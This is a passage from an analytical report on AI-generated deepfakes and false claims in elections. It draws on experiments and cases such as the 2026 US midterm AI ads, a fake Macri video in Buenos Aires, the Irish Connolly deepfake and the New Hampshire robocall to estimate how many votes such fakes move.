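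The effect on voting intentions was less consistent. The polished video reduced people's willingness to vote for Harris by 23%, and audio alone by 31%. These are proportional falls in a rating, not shares of voters lost, so a 23% fall would take a rating of 5.0 down to about 3.9. The fakes about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions in any format. When asked directly, 76–78% of participants identified the fake story, though 33% also said that a true story was fake.

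These results are easier to reconcile if credibility and reputation are separate outcomes. In Weikmann and colleagues' review, the experiments that found no significant difference between video and text, including Barari and colleagues', measured credibility, while Dan measured what people thought of the politician afterwards. A written accusation can be as believable as a video and still leave a weaker impression, because the reader never sees the politician do anything. Murphy's memory results also fit this explanation.

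The quality of a fake also affects whether people believe it. People tend to find genuine videos more credible than deepfakes, but that gap disappeared in experiments with high-quality fakes. In one experiment, a cheapfake was more credible than a deepfake, perhaps because viewers notice the flaws that complicated manipulation leaves behind. Visible flaws may cost a video any advantage it had over text. Readers are also more likely to believe written misinformation when it is only partly false.

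Studies that use only one or two stories can't separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the story. In the Irish study, the same formats hurt Harris but had no effect on McDonald, and that difference was larger than any between text and video. The study also split 443 people across several formats and two targets, so each percentage comes from a small group, which may be why audio seemed to do more damage than the best video. Dan's experiment had almost five times as many participants and used several messages, so one unusual clip was less likely to drive the result.

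The better evidence suggests that video damages a politician's reputation more than text does, so a platform has some reason to treat a faked recording of a scandal as more harmful than a written rumour about it. This doesn't apply to a claim like a false polling date, which does harm as long as voters believe it.

### AI attack ads in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns tested these ideas on a large scale in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of ads made or altered with AI in May and updated it in September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the group's October figures. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a post-election total, which Poynter reported and which may not come from the same tally.

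| Date | Source | AI ads | Spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer | Ads from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Wesleyan Media Project | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% | 70% |
| 4 September | Wesleyan Media Project | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| 11 October | Rogelberg | 220 | $137 million | over 70% | 81% |
| 12 November | Deck | – | $187 million | – | 90% |

The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 elections. Part of the growth during 2026 probably reflects better counting, because the researchers had only just begun coding ads themselves when they published the May figures. Still, 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the start of April. All the totals are too low, since no federal law requires campaigns to label AI and the less obvious uses are hard to spot.

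The totals are also too high as a measure of fabricated scandals, because an ad counts if AI made any part of it, even a stock shot of two people shaking hands. Spending on AI ads is also small compared with ordinary campaign advertising. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), the two parties' Senate candidates benefited from $463 million of advertising in the two weeks to 11 October. All the AI ads identified since the start of the cycle had cost less than a third of that.

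Many of the ads dramatised accusations that the sponsors could have made in conventional ads. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) gives examples. In Georgia, a super PAC allied with Senate Republicans showed the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, a joke about his reported spending on hair and makeup. In Michigan, another group showed the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game that had cards with slogans like "Death to America". In Pennsylvania, an ad for the Republican candidate for governor showed an AI-generated Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, announcing that he had fast-tracked data centres after receiving $5 million in contributions.

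The Georgia ads didn't mention AI, and state law doesn't require them to. The Michigan ad disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud. Solender counts four states that prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more that require some kind of disclosure.

It isn't clear how much a disclosure protects the target. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may recognise an ad as AI and still absorb its misinformation. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, makes a similar point about emotional impact in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). These are expert opinions, not measurements of the 2026 ads, but they agree with the Pelosi and Buma results and with the Cape Independence experiment, in which a note about AI made no measurable difference.

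### The ads against James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a target all year. In March, the Republicans' Senate campaign arm published the first ad, in which an AI-generated Talarico reads out his own old posts and comments approvingly on them. Reuters (2026) noted that the words "AI-generated" appeared in small, easy-to-miss type in the lower right-hand corner. Because the posts were real, the ad was a partly true fabrication, and research on text suggests people are more likely to believe fabrications of that kind.

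Later ads were further from anything he had said. In June, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted the singing ad (PolitiFact, 2026). An ad from his Republican opponent Ken Paxton's campaign showed Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech in which God is non-binary. A Texas bill that would have required political ads to disclose their use of AI had failed the year before (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Talarico said that he had tried to ban political deepfakes altogether as a state legislator.

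Talarico answered the ads with his own. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes one in which he walks through a warehouse full of televisions playing the Republican attacks and denies them one by one. Another, about Paxton and data centres, ended with the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI." Democrats elsewhere also avoided AI ads and used the Republican ones as evidence that the other party couldn't be trusted.

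Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton was taking an unnecessary risk, since neither party's voters trust AI and he could have relied on Talarico's real quotes without it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see either the March ad or the same posts read by an ordinary narrator, then comparing what each group thinks of both candidates.

Heavy spending on AI campaign ads doesn't prove that they persuade anyone. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates, based on one mayoral campaign, that such videos mostly spread among influencers who already support the candidate. The videos may bring in followers and donations without winning many local votes.

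Talarico won in November, but that doesn't show that the ads failed or backfired. His win is compatible with almost any effect, because nobody knows how the Texas election would have gone without them. If a candidate wins by four points after ads that pushed 1% of all voters from him to his opponent, he would have won by six without the ads. If the ads instead caused a backlash that brought 1% of all voters over to him, he would have won by only two without them.

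Too many other things could have moved the vote. Paxton's reputation and the national political mood would have mattered with or without AI, and there was also a great deal of conventional advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) puts spending on the race at over $112 million between 8 and 27 September, over four-fifths of it from outside groups and almost none from Paxton. Advertisers spent another $96 million in the following two weeks, only 27% of it supporting Talarico. Voters who saw an AI attack on him had probably seen several ordinary ones as well, so even if a survey found lower opinions of him among those voters, it couldn't show which ads were responsible.

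His replies complicate things further because each one denied the false claims but also showed them again, sometimes to people who may have missed the originals. Massie lost his primary after AI ads attacked him, and Talarico won his election, but the two results together are no more informative than either alone. If the AI ads worked about as well as the average 2020 ad for a Senate or House candidate, they could have decided a very close race, but no one could detect an effect of that size from a single statewide result.

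## False claims about voting, candidacies and the count

A voter who believes a false claim that their candidate has quit or their polling place has moved can act on it without changing their political views, so party loyalty and familiarity with the candidates offer little protection.

The effect on people who believe such a claim can therefore be very large. In the earlier example, a fabricated scandal moved three in every hundred believers. A false report that a candidate has withdrawn could move most of the candidate's supporters who believe it, and a voter who is sure the election is on Wednesday won't turn up on Tuesday unless someone corrects them. But these facts are easy to check, and a candidate or an election office can settle them with one statement.

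The claims also differ in whom or what they harm. A false report that a candidate has withdrawn affects the votes of that candidate's supporters, while a false election date can cause any voter to miss the election. A claim that the count was rigged usually comes too late to change votes, but it damages trust in the result.

### Fabricated withdrawals

The best-documented case comes from the city of Buenos Aires, which elected half of its 60 legislators on 18 May 2025. The night before, during the legal ban on campaigning, accounts on X posted an AI-made video of Mauricio Macri, a former president who leads the centre-right party PRO. The fake Macri announced that PRO was withdrawing its lead candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and asked people to vote for Manuel Adorni, President Javier Milei's spokesman and candidate.

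According to the ruling in Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires' *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025), PRO's alliance complained at 22:57 on the Saturday. The court's staff found the video on nine accounts, and Macri had already denied it on his own verified account. Before 3 a.m., the judges signed an order giving X two hours to delete the posts. However, the two hours began only when X received the order, and the judges left the complainants to draft and deliver it.

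By then the video had spread widely. Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Prevención contra la desinformación electoral con inteligencia artificial* (2025), a bill that six lawmakers proposed in response, reports more than 14 million views. Milei reposted the video and later said it was clearly a joke, according to Buenos Aires Times' *From 'Caputito' to 'Fat Dan'* (2025).

Adorni came first with 30.13% of the vote, the Peronist Leandro Santoro second with 27.34%, and Lospennato third with 15.93% (MercoPress, *Buenos Aires City ruling party dealt major blow by Milei's LLA*, 2025). Turnout was 53% of 2.5 million eligible voters (Skopeliti, *Javier Milei's party comes first in Buenos Aires election upset*, 2025). That is roughly 1.3 million ballots, so Adorni beat Santoro by about 37,000 votes and Lospennato received about 211,000.

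Whether the video could have put Adorni in first place depends on how many Lospennato supporters saw it and how many of those believed it. This assumes that all the supporters who believed it abandoned her, and that seven in ten of them voted for Adorni and the rest stayed at home.

| Her supporters who saw it | Those who believed it | Supporters lost | Votes gained by Adorni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 8,800 | 6,200 |
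| 50% | 11% | 12,300 | 8,600 |
| 50% | 40% | 52,800 | 36,900 |

In the last row, the video accounts for almost exactly all of Adorni's lead. In that scenario, Lospennato would have had about 264,000 votes without the video, and one in five of her supporters would have seen it, believed it and acted on it.

The second row seems closer to the truth. It uses the 11% of respondents in Barari and colleagues' experiments who failed to identify a deepfake of Donald Trump resigning, the tested claim most similar to a sudden withdrawal. Macri's denial was also circulating on the same platform. But a deal between two right-wing parties is easier to believe than Trump resigning. The 14 million views don't show which row is right, because they include repeat views, people outside the city and people who watched the video after learning that it was fake.

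Even in the second row, Adorni gains 8,600 votes in a few hours from a claim that changed nobody's opinion. That was about two-thirds of a percentage point in the city's election, which allocates seats roughly in proportion to votes, so it would probably have moved one seat at most. It would have been enough to change the result of a single-winner race with a margin of half a point. The lawmakers behind the bill say they don't know how many people changed their vote.

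Argentina already had a law that might cover election deepfakes. In *Dictamen Número 2439/2025*, Gonzalez (2025), a federal prosecutor, discusses a constitutional lawyer's petition for the state to label AI content and remove election deepfakes quickly. The petition cites the offence of using deceit to get someone to vote a certain way or abstain, which carries two months to two years in prison. The government replied that it lacked the power to take these measures and that there was too little time before the October elections. Gonzalez thought the court should hear the case.

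Similar fake videos appeared before the national vote on 26 October. One showed Jorge Taiana, the lead Peronist candidate in Buenos Aires province, announcing that he was dropping out, and another showed Macri backing a rival party. Prosecutors opened investigations into both (OECD's *Argentine Justice Investigates AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Targeting Political Candidates During 2025 Elections* (2025)). *Quinto panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025), by the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado, reports that the fake videos in circulation mainly featured false changes to candidacies and false endorsements, and that people spread them within hours of the vote.

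The Taiana video was cruder than the Macri one, and his teeth changed shape between frames. But José Luis Espert, the lead candidate of Milei's party in the same province, really had withdrawn three weeks earlier, which may have made a second withdrawal seem more plausible. Taiana's list lost by less than a percentage point, so even a small effect could have decided the race. Nobody measured whether the video had one, and Taiana's party would have had a strong reason to remind its voters that he was still running.

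On the day of Bangladesh's general election in January 2024, fake videos on Facebook showed two independent candidates, Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum, withdrawing from their races, according to the local fact-checking group Dismislab. Nigar won and Begum lost. Voters had only hours to find out that the videos were false, but nobody seems to have established how many saw them before voting, so the two results can't show whether the videos had any effect.

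### The Irish presidential deepfake

In the Irish case, one video contained two false claims. A few days before the presidential election of 24 October 2025, an account called RTÉ News AI posted on Facebook what looked like a bulletin from the national broadcaster. Catherine Connolly, the favourite, appeared to withdraw. An AI copy of the broadcaster's political correspondent then announced that the vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

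The video was online for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views and 200 shares before Meta removed the account, according to The Irish Times's *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Meta acted after the Irish Independent contacted it. Ireland's Electoral Commission had also raised concerns, and the video drew tens of thousands of views on X as well as on Facebook, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*. The account had posted other fake bulletins, and The Irish Post puts the views for the series at nearly 200,000. The media regulator contacted Meta and reminded it of its duty under EU law to protect elections.

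Connolly called the video a "disgraceful attempt to mislead voters" (Osborne, *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says*) and lodged a complaint. The Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025) quotes an intellectual property specialist who thought Irish law protected people poorly against misleading fakes.

She won by almost 490,000 votes. Even if each of those 200,000 views had come from a different supporter who then stayed at home, the lost votes would have been less than half her margin. Turnout was 45.8%, 1.9 points higher than in 2018, according to the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. The video may still have kept some people at home, but it can't have had a large effect.

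The false claim that the election was cancelled was arguably worse than the false claim that Connolly had withdrawn. Connolly supporters who believed she had withdrawn would not vote for her, but most would still vote for someone. The cancellation claim would keep Humphreys' supporters at home too if they believed it.

One candidate in the same election really did withdraw. Jim Gavin, who was running for one of the governing parties, stopped campaigning in early October, too late to come off the ballot paper. An Irish Times poll had him at 5% a week before the vote, and he ended up with about 7%. So some people still vote for a candidate, out of loyalty or protest, even when the withdrawal is real, weeks old and widely reported. The Buenos Aires example is therefore a little too strong in assuming that everyone who believes a candidate has withdrawn will abandon them.

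### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state answered calls from a recorded voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. The voice advised Democrats not to vote on Tuesday and to save their vote for November, though voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed a number belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping run a campaign for Biden.

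Biden needed a write-in campaign because he wasn't on the New Hampshire ballot. The national party had given South Carolina the first primary, but New Hampshire went ahead anyway. Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes the call as the first known use of voice cloning on a significant scale to deter Americans from voting. The audio reportedly cost a dollar to make.

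Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, was behind it. Phillips' campaign denied any involvement. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, ruled within weeks that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls cover AI-generated voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million.

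In the criminal case, New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party didn't recognise it.

Biden won with about 64% of the vote. Nobody has published an estimate of how the call affected turnout. The state's attorney general initially estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, and Democrats cast about 124,000 ballots. If 20,000 calls had reached people who planned to vote, and 5% of them had stayed home as a result, turnout would have fallen by 1,000, or less than 1%, which is too small to notice in the statewide total.

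It might have been visible in individual records. The phone companies know which numbers the calls went to, and New Hampshire records who voted. A researcher with both lists could compare people who got the call with similar people who didn't. Kramer didn't choose the numbers at random, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be better than the guess above. Opportunities for such a comparison are probably rare.

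False voting instructions are much older than AI. According to the Brennan Center, robocalls on the day of Texas' 2020 primary told people that voting was the next day, and in 2018 and 2020 false rumours spread in Latino communities that immigration officers were patrolling polling places.

During the 2016 campaign, the social media influencer Douglass Mackey posted fake Hillary Clinton ads telling supporters that they could vote by text message. Prosecutors said the number in the ads received texts from at least 4,900 phone numbers. The number of lost votes must have been lower, and could have been close to zero, because some of those people were probably curious or joking, and anyone who texted could still vote properly. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy.

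### How much a real change costs turnout

The closest evidence on false notices comes from real changes to voting. The classic study, Brady and McNulty's *Turning Out to Vote* (2011), covers California's 2003 recall election, for which Los Angeles County cut its polling places from about 5,000 to under 2,000. It compares voters who had to go somewhere new with similar voters who kept their usual polling place.

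Voting at polling places fell by 3.03 percentage points among people whose polling place had changed. Some voted by post instead, a rise of 1.18 points, so overall turnout fell by 1.85 points. Part of the drop came from the longer journey and part from the trouble of finding out where to go. A false notice mainly makes it harder to find out where to go.

Later work suggests that the loss in turnout can be even smaller. In *Polling Place Changes and Political Participation*, Clinton, Eubank and colleagues (2021) followed more than two million voters in North Carolina across three presidential elections. People whose polling place changed were less likely to vote on election day, but early voting made up almost all of the difference.

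These figures are a reasonable ceiling for the effect of a false notice about where to vote. A voter whose polling place has really moved has to travel to the new one, while a voter who gets a false notice can check a website or ask a neighbour and still vote at the usual place. A false notice on election day leaves no time for a postal vote, so the ceiling in that case is nearer 3 points than 1.85.

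In the earlier example, a 3-point drop in turnout among 40,000 believers would keep 1,200 people at home. If the notice arrived on election day, the effect would have no time to fade, so all 1,200 votes would be lost, compared with the 600 votes that the fabricated scandal moved after its effect faded.

A false date or a false cancellation has no such ceiling. Someone who turns up at the wrong building at 5 p.m. can still find the right one, but someone who turns up a day late can't vote. If half of those 40,000 believers had planned to vote in person on election day, up to 20,000 votes would be at risk. The 40% belief rate is surely too high here, because the news, campaigns and colleagues all mention the vote on election day. A 5% belief rate would mean 5,000 believers and up to 2,500 lost votes, which is still about four times as many as the scandal moved by election day.

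People who have never voted may be the easiest to mislead. Many Americans, particularly those who haven't voted before, mistakenly doubt that their ballot is secret. In *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?*, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of accurate letters, sent before the 2010 election, explaining how the law protects ballot secrecy. Turnout rose by more than three points, or about a fifth, among registered people with no record of voting, and didn't measurably change among people who had voted before.

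If a letter can bring people to the polls by removing a false worry about voting, a false claim that creates such a worry can presumably keep them away. The experiment doesn't show that the two effects are the same size. A scare might have a larger effect than a reassurance, or a smaller one if it mostly reaches people who weren't going to vote anyway.

### Claims of danger

A false claim of danger can disrupt voting even if no voter hears it, because officials have to respond. On 3 November 2026, during the US midterms, a bomb threat briefly forced voting outdoors at a polling place in Ohio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). A bomb threat also forced voting outdoors at a Michigan high school while police searched the building (Scripps News, 2026, *Voting moved outside following bomb threat at Michigan polling location*).

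Nothing suggests that AI played a part in either threat. Moving outside let people keep voting, though how many gave up and went home is unknown. A fake picture of an emergency would affect voters directly, and its effect is harder to bound than that of a wrong address. A voter who thinks the polling place is on fire can wait for the all-clear, but one who fears arrest or violence may not vote at all that day. The Los Angeles figures measure inconvenience and don't capture the effect of fear.

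### Claims that the count was rigged

Claims of fraud usually appear once voting has started and go on for weeks after it ends, so the formula for votes moved doesn't suit most of them. But these claims can change whether the losing side accepts the result.

Accusations of irregularities spread early on election day 2026, though nobody had verified any wrongdoing in the hours before polls closed (PBS News' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026)). DiMolfetta reports that equipment problems in New York and Florida prompted unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. Because the equipment problems were real, the people spreading this false explanation didn't need to fabricate evidence. Fake images could still add to such a story, and the Brennan Center has tested whether AI tools will make them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still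 Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

*Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief among co-partisans* (Lyons and Workman, 2022) reports an experiment on the effect of a politician's accusation. Just after the November 2021 elections, 2,111 Americans each read one of five simulated local news articles. Four quoted a Democratic or Republican elected official who pointed out that far fewer people than usual had skipped the lesser races on their 2020 ballot. In two of these, the official also alleged that the other party had rigged voting machines to fill in those votes, while in the other two the official only raised the question. The fifth article was about cooking.

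The open accusation increased belief among people in the official's own party. On the study's scale, Democrats' agreement that Republicans had rigged the machines rose from 1.90 to 2.59 (about 0.6 standard deviations), and Republicans' agreement that Democrats were responsible rose from 3.26 to 3.51 (about 0.2). Republicans probably moved less because they started much higher, after a year of hearing that the 2020 election had been stolen. Merely raising the question had no detectable effect, but the hint was so mild that some readers may have missed it.

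Confidence in elections fell after the open accusations, whichever party the reader supported. Readers from the accused party generally didn't accept the conspiracy theory, and some rejected it more firmly, but they were still less sure that officials count votes fairly and keep ballots safe. The share of people who believe the accusation therefore understates the damage. These readers may have lost confidence because such an accusation makes politics in general look less honest, even to people who think the accuser is lying.

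The finding has limits. Satisfaction with democracy and willingness to donate towards election security didn't measurably change. When the researchers first asked an open question about why fewer people had skipped races, only 8–10% offered a conspiracy theory, and the share was no higher among those who had read one. Readers agreed with the accusation when asked about it directly but rarely brought it up themselves. The participants were also fairly young internet users who answered within minutes.

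### Whether fraud claims keep people at home

People who think the count is rigged have a reason not to vote, but they may also be angry enough to make sure they vote. In the 2018 experiment on false political articles, reading one raised people's stated intention to vote, though those articles weren't mainly about fraud.

The best real-world test came in Georgia. After Biden narrowly won the state in 2020, Donald Trump and other Republicans claimed fraud for two months, up to the January 2021 runoffs that decided control of the Senate. *Online Engagement with 2020 Election Misinformation and Turnout in the 2021 Georgia Runoff Election* (Green, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) matched 40,000 Twitter users to the state's voting records.

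People who had liked or shared tweets promoting the fraud theories were slightly less likely to vote than the researchers expected from their other characteristics, while those who had liked or shared tweets against the theories were slightly more likely to vote. These are only correlations, since people who shared the theories may already have lost interest in voting after Trump's defeat.

Republicans lost both seats, the closer one by 1.2 points. The association in the Twitter data looks too weak to show by itself that fraud claims caused the losses. It does show that the people making the accusations ran some risk of discouraging their own voters, which is a reason to be less sure that a fake video of election fraud would help one particular side.

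### Who can restore trust

The evidence on trust is more consistent, since Lyons and Workman's result agrees with what Berlinski and colleagues found using real tweets alleging fraud. Who defends the count also matters. Clayton and Willer's *Endorsements from Republican Politicians Can Increase Confidence in U.S. Elections* (2023) showed Republican voters real statements by Republican politicians affirming that the 2020 election was legitimate. Those voters became more confident in the result than a control group.

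These politicians were arguing against their own side's interest, which by Calvert's reasoning makes them more convincing than a Democrat offering the same assurance. But the survey respondents heard no rebuttal. Outside the survey, Trump and his allies attacked Republicans who vouched for the 2020 result, and most Republican voters went on doubting it for years.

If an official from the voter's own party can repair confidence, a fake of that official could probably damage it. A fabricated confession by a Republican election official in a Republican county would gain credibility because such an official has no obvious motive to lie. It would also be a kind of false evidence that Lyons and Workman's readers never saw. The fake Slovak recording came close, but it imitated a party leader, not the person in charge of counting. No published experiment seems to have tested a faked election official,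 even though the 2024 industry accord lists election officials among the people it is meant to protect.

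## Allowing for disbelief, correction and time

Most of the estimates so far use the same two guesses, that 40% of the people who see a fabrication believe it and that half of its effect remains on election day. Neither fits every claim. In experiments, the share of viewers who believe a fake ranges from about 10% to 80%, depending mostly on what it asserts. How much of the effect remains depends on how soon people vote and whether somebody they trust can deny the claim before then.

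### How many people believe a fake

The 40% comes from Barari and colleagues, who ran two experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. In the first, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra.

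The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis. The video didn't hurt Warren's image significantly more than the audio, the text or even the attack ad. People over 65 reacted more strongly to the fakes but were as good at detecting them as younger people. Knowing a lot about politics made no difference.

In the second experiment, the same people looked through eight news clips and tried to pick out the deepfakes. The detection rates of 89% for the fake Trump resignation and 21% for the fake Clinton remark come from this task. The 11% who missed the fake resignation was used above as the belief rate for the fake Macri withdrawal. That rate is probably too low, because the participants knew to look for fakes, unlike someone scrolling at home.

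Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, tested plausibility more directly. They made three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi from the same footage, keeping the background and tone of voice the same and changing only her words. In one she called for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together, much as the real Pelosi has done. In the others she attacked her own party or praised her opponents. The 601 American participants wrote down their thoughts about the video they had watched. The researchers did not ask about credibility, to avoid arousing suspicion. Of those who saw the call for unity, 69.6% accepted it as genuine, compared with 38.5% of those who saw one of the other two fakes.

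All three fakes were equally well made, yet people found more wrong with the footage when the words were out of character. Among those who doubted an out-of-character clip, 41.8% said it looked artificial or manipulated, compared with 15.6% of those who doubted the call for unity. Viewers seem to start looking for flaws once they hear something odd. Better tools can remove the flaws but not the mismatch between the words and Pelosi's known views, which 47.1% of those who doubted the out-of-character clips pointed to.

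Those clips date from 2022. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026), students used publicly available tools to make deepfake versions of real videos about an invented housing measure. Each of 632 Americans watched one video, real or fake, and learned only afterwards that it might have been a deepfake. Of those who had seen a fake, 16.4% identified it, 58.7% thought it was real and the rest were unsure. People who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who said they weren't familiar with them at all.

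The fakes also changed opinions about as much as the real videos did. But the researchers counted movement in either direction as change, and every participant saw a video, so the experiment can't show how persuasive either kind was.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed participants, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips, each showing one person speaking in public. The participants caught 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent video generators, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, which consist mainly of altered or animated faces. They caught only 25.2% of the fakes that one generator had made from the first frame of a real video, and they called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so in effect they could not tell those fakes from real footage. The best of nine automated detectors scored 69.7 on a scale where guessing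 scores 50 and perfect sorting scores 100.

| What the fake showed | Source | Accepted it, or failed to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton making a routine point about taxes | Washington University in St. Louis | 79% |
| Pelosi calling for the parties to come together | Hameleers and colleagues | 69.6% |
| A speaker arguing about a housing measure | Amacher and colleagues | 58.7% |
| A scandal about Warren | Washington University in St. Louis | 42–44% |
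| Pelosi attacking her own party or praising her opponents | Hameleers and colleagues | 38.5% |
| Trump resigning | Washington University in St. Louis | 11% |

The researchers asked different questions of different people, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures. The two best recent tests don't show how many people would believe a 2026-quality video of a well-known politician saying something out of character, because one used silent clips and the other an uncontroversial policy.

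Text can also misstate a politician's views without raising suspicion. PsyPost's *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* describes an experiment in which people preferred AI-written answers in politicians' names to the politicians' real ones. The researchers examined some of the pairs that participants thought conveyed different messages, and in about 26% of those, the AI had taken a completely different position from the politician. Few people remember where a politician stands on every issue, so a false position on a minor one may not surprise them.

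### The trade-off between surprise and belief

A claim that contradicts what people know about a politician would tell them more if it were true, but they also have more reason to doubt it. The invented endorsement numbers from earlier allow a rough calculation. An ally's endorsement raised a voter's confidence that the candidate was acceptable by 2.4 percentage points, from 30%, while an opponent's raised it by 38 points.

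If 80% of viewers believe a fake endorsement from the ally, the average gain per viewer is 1.9 points (80% of 2.4). A fake endorsement from the opponent, which would be a defection from their own side, produces the same average gain if only 5% believe it (5% of 38). If 38.5% believe it, the share who accepted the out-of-character Pelosi clips, the average gain is almost 15 points, nearly eight times the ally's. Even if only 11% believe it, the share who were fooled by the fake resignation, the average gain is about 4 points.

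The gap is smaller for real endorsements. In Knight and Chiang's study, newspapers moved up to 3% of readers with a surprising endorsement and less than 1% with an expected one. If the ratio is three to one, a fake defection needs a belief rate of about 27% to match the ally's endorsement. The Pelosi clips would reach that rate, but the Trump resignation wouldn't.

The calculation also assumes that people who believe in the defection draw a conclusion about the candidate. Some will instead draw one about the defector, such as that he has sold out, and will learn nothing about the candidate from his endorsement. The table below shows how this changes the result, using the original gain of 38 points.

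| Believers who reject the defector | Average gain per believer (points) | Belief rate needed to match the ally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 5% |
| Half | 19 | 10% |
| Three-quarters | 9.5 | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 3.8 | 50% |

With a belief rate of 38.5%, a fake defection moves more votes than a fake endorsement from an ally until about 87% of believers reject the defector. If the three-to-one ratio from the newspapers is closer to the truth, it moves fewer once 31% of them do. Nobody has measured this share, but Pelosi's own supporters turned on her after the fake Capitol riot clip, which suggests that rejecting the politician is common. So a fake defection probably moves more votes than a fake endorsement, but much less than eight times as many, and the advantage could disappear.

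Disbelief doesn't protect the person depicted as much. In *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, participants found a plausible deepfake of a prominent Democrat more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones damaged the politician's standing more. A fabricated endorsement that nobody believes does little for the endorsed candidate, but it may still reduce support for the supposed defector. If the supposed defector is also on the ballot, that may be its main effect.

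### How quickly the effect fades

Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, measured how long a leader's influence on policy opinions lasts. In January 2021 they asked Americans five policy questions, such as whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve. For each question, they randomly chose whether a participant would learn where Trump and Obama stood. Learning this moved participants' opinions about half a point on a seven-point scale towards the position of the leader from their preferred party.

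When 773 participants took a second survey three days later, 48% of the effect remained. Participants could have repeated their first answers from memory, so the researchers had asked some of them for their opinions only in the second survey. The effect lasted at least as well in that group.

The true figure could be anywhere between 10% and 84%. Tappin and Hewitt found only one earlier test of this kind, by Alexander Coppock, in which a smaller initial effect of 0.13 standard deviations had disappeared after ten days. The two results are compatible if a cue loses half of its remaining effect every three days, because only a tenth would be left after ten days, too little for a survey to detect. On that assumption, about 80% of the effect remains after one day, 20% after a week and 4% after two weeks. But the range Tappin and Hewitt report is consistent with a half-life of anywhere from one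 to twelve days.

The effects of arguments seem to last longer than those of cues. Coppock and two colleagues found that about half of the effect of newspaper opinion pieces remained after a month. About two-fifths of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation was still there a month later. Cues may be easier to forget because they give people a conclusion without reasons. But people in real campaigns can see the same cue many times, and each repetition could renew its effect.

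A false statement about voting probably doesn't fade in this way, so how long it lasts depends on whether a correction arrives, not on how much time passes. It also depends on when each person votes. Where people can vote by post or in person for several weeks, a false claim that appears two weeks before election day can still reach some of them an hour before they fill in their ballots.

### Who can disprove a claim

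For most fabricated events, someone can say whether they happened. That person's denial helps less if they would also deny a true claim.

A denial is weak evidence that a clip is fake if the person would probably deny it even if it were real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that a clip is genuine. If it shows a senator endorsing a candidate, the senator might deny it 99% of the time if it is fake and 2% of the time if it is real, so a denial should lower the voter's estimate to about 1%. If it shows the senator taking a bribe in a private room, the senator might deny it 99% of the time if it is fake and perhaps 90% of the time if it is real, so a denial should lower the estimate only to about 38%.

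| Claim | Who can settle it | How convincing a denial is |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement or defection | The person who supposedly made it | Very, unless the clip supposedly leaked from a private conversation |
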